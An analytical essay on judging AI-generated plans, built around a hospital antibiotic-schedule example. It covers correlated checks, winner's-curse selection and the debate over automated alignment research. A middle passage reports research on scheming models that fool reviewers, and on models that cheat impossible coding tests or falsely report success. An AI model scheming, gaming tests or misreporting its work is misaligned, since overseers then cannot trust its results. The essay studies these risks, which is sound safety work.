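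Doctors face the same problem when they repeat a diagnostic test. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice. The first test detected 9 of 10 cancers. If the errors had been independent, a second test should have raised the share detected by at least one test to 99%, but it stayed at 90% because both tests missed the same patient. Ten patients is a very small sample, but the 1,299 patients without cancer also had more matching results than independence predicts. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* reports a similar excess of matching results across five tests for a bacterial infection. All five were positive in 69 patients, while a model with independent errors predicted 49.

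Adding judges to a panel can hide their shared bias, because the average score becomes much steadier but stays almost as biased. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) uses the example of twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would, but it cuts the random noise to 0.29 of a single judge's.

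Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to AI safety. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one in 10 billion cases if they were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai rated seven safety techniques against seven general ways such techniques fail. Three techniques that fit easily into current training, all based on feedback from people or other models, shared nearly all their weaknesses. Debate seemed better at exposing a deceptive model, but it shared other weaknesses with these three, such as failing when an answer is as hard to judge as to produce. The analysis is theoretical, and the ratings are Dung and Mai's own judgements.

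They recommend favouring techniques that fail under different conditions, even if each is less reliable alone. The hospital's numbers support this. After a plan passes one check, the chance of harm is 3.6%. A second check of equal quality that always agrees with the first leaves that chance unchanged. Passing an independent check lowers it to 2.4%, even if that check passes 60% of harmful plans, twice as many as the first.

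The committee could try to measure the correlation on old plans with known faults. If each check passes 30% of harmful plans, two independent checks would both pass 9% of them, and two checks with a correlation of 0.15 would both pass about 12%. Reliably telling those rates apart would take roughly 700 harmful plans, which no hospital has, so the committee will have to use separate people, records and models for each check and assume that some correlation remains.

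### Choosing the best of many plans

The 10% starting figure applies to a plan that nobody selected. An AI system can write hundreds of schedules in an afternoon, and the staff may forward only the highest-rated one.

If rating errors are random, this selection does some good, but it makes the chosen plan look better than it is because, as Arbuzov notes, the winner tends to have the largest error. If true quality and rating error vary equally, the best-rated of 100 plans will on average be rated about 3.5 standard deviations of true quality above the mean. Its true quality will on average be only half that far above the mean, which still makes it much better than most of the plans.

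The predicted gain can also be entirely false. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model's predictions are accurate and calibrated overall, but the option it predicts to be best achieves nothing, because the model makes its largest error where data are sparse. The same could happen with a schedule unlike anything a hospital has tried, since there is little data on such schedules.

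Selection is most dangerous when a flaw raises the rating. Suppose 1 plan in 100 relies on heavy use of the last-line drug that the raters overlook, so its predicted infections look better than any other plan's. Another 9 in 100 are harmful in ways that don't affect the rating, and 90 are safe. If the staff pick the best-rated of n plans, the chance that it is harmful is

(1 − 0.99ⁿ) + 0.99ⁿ × 9/99.

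| Plans the staff choose from | Chance the chosen plan is harmful | Chance after it passes three independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 67% | 6.9% |

The last column is probably too optimistic, because a danger that fooled the raters may fool the other checks too.

Resubmitting plans until one passes has a similar effect. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found that the more attempts a model needed to get a mathematical answer past an imperfect check, the more likely that answer was to be wrong. Repeated failures are evidence that the problem is hard for the model. Suppose a check passes every good plan and 10% of bad ones, and the committee thinks it equally likely that 20% or 1% of the system's plans are good. If the first plan passes, it has a 46% chance of being bad. If ten plans fail and the eleventh passes, that plan has a 76% chance of being bad.

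Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect of repeated selection by having language models rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored higher on a small test. After the first round, only 4–39% of rewrites were real improvements. The final score was higher than the accuracy on questions the loop had never used, by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

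They also give a rule for how large a measured gain should be before anyone accepts a change. If proposed changes have an average true effect of μ, a spread of s around that average and an independent measurement error of e, the best single decision is to accept only gains above

τ = −μe²/s².

Suppose changes to the schedule add 2 infections a month on average, with a standard deviation of 2 in their true effects and 4 in the measurement error. The hospital should ignore any apparent improvement smaller than 2 × 16/4 = 8 infections a month. However, the stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tested did not beat the simple one over whole runs, possibly because a version that wins partly by luck has an inflated score that later versions must beat, which makes the simple rule stricter than it looks.

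LLM judges that seem adequate on average can be poor at choosing the best output. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge whose scores correlated at 0.47 with reference labels. When used to pick the best of four answers, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have. It was better at telling easy questions from hard ones than at ranking answers to the same question. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) also found that judges of AI research agents were less accurate at picking the one good run from a group than at comparing two runs.

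The committee should ask how many plans the system wrote and how many attempts failed, then assess the chosen plan with people and evidence not involved in choosing it. In Hu and Tang's loops, scoring the first and final versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average exaggeration, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### The case against automated safety research

Bowkis and colleagues argued in May 2026 that automating alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, could end in disaster even if no AI agent tries to sabotage it. Correlation and selection are central to their argument. In the plan they examine, AI agents study how to make the next generation of agents safe, and those agents do the same for the generation after. At each step, people combine the research into an overall safety assessment and decide whether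 to release the next agent.

Agents that learn from people's flawed judgements about safety will inherit the mistakes, and reviewers with the same blind spots won't notice them.

Training for approval has the same effect as choosing the best-rated plan, because it removes the errors reviewers can see and leaves the rest. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent setting up a test for scheming might give a file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer could miss this because no colleague has ever done it.

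The results may also be correlated, because the agents share training data and methods, and their papers may share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and each suggest that the next agent is not scheming. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50% and, using the hospital's pass rates, each paper is reassuring about 30% of scheming agents and 90% of honest ones. If the papers' errors were independent, ten reassuring papers would cut the chance of scheming to about 1 in 59,000. But if there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers would be as reassuring about scheming agents as about honest ones, the chance of scheming is about 5%, and a hundred more papers based on the same theory would not lower it.

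Finally, researchers can't safely correct their mistakes by testing, the way physicists corrected the aether theory, because the test that would expose an error is releasing a dangerous agent.

The weakest part of the argument is its evidence about undetected errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Those figures show that models make serious errors, but they include only errors that researchers caught. Nobody can directly count the errors that reviewers miss, so their frequency remains uncertain.

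### Can iteration or easier tasks solve the problem?

One reply is that science has always contained errors and corrects them by repeated testing. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay by a researcher at Anthropic, argues that people will still be able to read the work of an AI system that does research at a human level. Such a system could try many ideas, and people could then filter the results and have models replicate the most interesting ones many times. Replication would expose chance findings and coding mistakes, but not an assumption that every replication shares. Filtering many results for the most interesting ones also adds selection pressure.

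There is good evidence that automated researchers can make progress when their results are measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception and flattery. For every fault, the method that scored best on the tests the agents could optimise also beat the untrained model on a separate test the agents never saw. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, but optimising on a single test did not produce a method that generalised.

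Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests can score, which avoids the problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe. They acknowledge that each reported score is the best of roughly 150 methods and is therefore too high. Their results support automating research on known, measurable faults, but don't show whether an agent could judge that a new system has no unknown faults.

In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about work that experiments or formal proofs can check, because people have a good record of evaluating it. He is less optimistic about conceptual work, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it. He proposes automating the first kind and using it to find better ways of checking the second.

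Another approach is to train models on easier tasks, where people can recognise good answers, and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, which it sometimes does. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model with a weak one as its teacher. They recovered 97% of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model's best possible result, compared with 23% for two human researchers. On tasks it had not been developed for, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method made coding worse, and the best one did not significantly improve a full-scale Claude model.

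Other studies suggest that skills transfer less well as tasks become less alike:

- *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found only limited transfer between easy and hard tasks in either direction.
- *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easy problems usually helped with harder ones of the same form. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, the benefit was close to zero or negative unless the researchers used a special two-stage training schedule.
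- In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), an image model trained on simple scenes improved by 17, 8 and 1 percentage points on three increasingly complex sets of tasks. It learned to satisfy single requirements more reliably than many at once.

The last result is discouraging for plans, which have to satisfy many requirements together. Better training also can't remove the need for somebody to judge performance on a task to find out whether a skill has carried over to it, and people can't reliably do that here.

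Both replies therefore work best where mistakes are visible and the damage can be repaired. A hospital can improve its infection forecasts by trial and error because it gets a new count every month, but it can't learn to protect the last-line drug that way because it couldn't reverse the loss of the drug.

### Acting before the committee is certain

The committee can also try the plan on one ward before deciding whether to adopt it fully. Suppose the checks always agree, so the chance of harm after three passes is 3.6% and immediate adoption has an expected loss of 2.6 times the plan's gain. If the plan is harmful, the trial would do 1% of the damage of full adoption and have an 80% chance of revealing the harm.

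If the trial goes well, the chance of harm falls to 0.7%, which is below the limit. Trying the plan first and adopting it only if nothing goes wrong has an expected value of about a fifth of the plan's gain, even after counting the damage the trial could do.

The result depends on whether the harm would appear during the trial. If the danger is resistance that builds up over years, a short trial might reveal it only 20% of the time. A clean trial would then leave a 2.9% chance of harm, so the committee should still reject the plan. With these numbers, the trial has to catch about 74% of harmful plans for the policy to break even.

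A small trial can also have irreversible effects. The committee can end a one-ward trial in a day, but it can't undo the spread of resistant bacteria that have left with a patient. The committee could start with common, interchangeable drugs and add riskier ones in stages, moving to the next stage only after the current one meets a target set in advance.

#### When to stop

A stopping rule specifies in advance which result will end the trial, so that staff who have invested in the plan can't explain away a bad month. If the ward checks every month for a year and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of stopping a harmless trial is 46%. Reducing the monthly chance to 0.4% lowers the yearly chance to about 5%, but a real problem then takes longer to trigger the rule, so it is better to accept more false alarms when the harm is severe.

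Some statistical tests stay valid however often staff check the results. Hu and Tang describe one that works like a series of bets. In the hospital, it would compare the trial ward each week with a similar ward on current practice, ignoring ties. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets half of her money each week that the trial ward will have more infections. A win multiplies her money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the schedule does no harm, the bets are at best fair, so the chance that she ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The hospital stops the trial if she reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or more wins if she loses some weeks. The guarantee fails if one outbreak affects several weeks, so the ward would have to count each outbreak only once.

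#### Waiting and refusing

If the chance of harm is below the 1% limit, adopting the plan is better than never adopting it, but waiting may be better still. Suppose the plan's gain would be spread evenly over ten years, and a one-year laboratory study would establish for certain whether the plan is harmful. With independent checks and a 0.4% chance of harm, adopting now has an expected value of 0.59 times the full gain. Waiting for the study gives up a tenth of the gain but avoids the disaster, so its expected value is 0.90 times the full gain. Waiting is worthwhile if the study takes less than about four years. If the committee would learn nothing from the study, waiting only loses a year of benefits.

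Waiting is valuable because it keeps options open. The hospital can adopt the schedule next year, but it can't restore a drug that no longer works. Dung and Mai similarly suggest keeping alternative safety methods in reserve in AI development, in case the current ones stop working.

Sometimes no feasible check can bring the risk below the limit. The checks may be too similar, the harm too slow to show up in a trial, and the loss permanent. The committee should then refuse the plan as written, however good its ratings. It can also ask the AI system to remove the dangerous part. A schedule that never uses the last-line drug may prevent fewer infections, but whether that drug keeps working would depend much less on how well the committee can estimate a very small probability. Related drugs could still promote resistance to it, so the revised schedule would need its own check.

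### What caution costs

Each added check rejects some good plans. With three independent checks, 27% of safe plans fail at least one, and with ten, 65% do. If the checks always agree and the committee therefore refuses everything, it turns down 810 safe plans for every 30 disasters it prevents. Refusing everything is the right choice when a disaster is 100 times as bad as a success is good. If a disaster were only 10 times as bad, the committee could accept up to a 9% chance of one and should adopt every plan that passed.

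The losses are probably greatest among the most original plans. If a safe plan rests on reasoning that reviewers can't follow, each check might pass it half the time, and it would pass all three 12.5% of the time. The committee would reject seven out of eight such plans, some of which might be much better than anything doctors had thought of.

Rejection is also weaker evidence against a plan than the people rejecting it think. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent the same submissions to two separate committees. According to Arbuzov, about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021).

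The committee can reduce these drawbacks by basing its standard on what could go wrong, not on how strange the plan seems. It doesn't need to understand why a schedule works if it can limit the damage when the schedule fails. It could try a puzzling rotation among common drugs on one ward, but it should hold an equally puzzling plan for the last-line drug until somebody can explain it.

The committee can also look for plans it was wrong to reject. If it rejects 200 plans in a year, it could give 20 of them, chosen at random, to an outside panel that doesn't know the verdicts, and run small trials of any that the panel considers harmless. If several of those work, the committee has evidence that its checks are too strict, which it would never get by studying only the plans it adopted.
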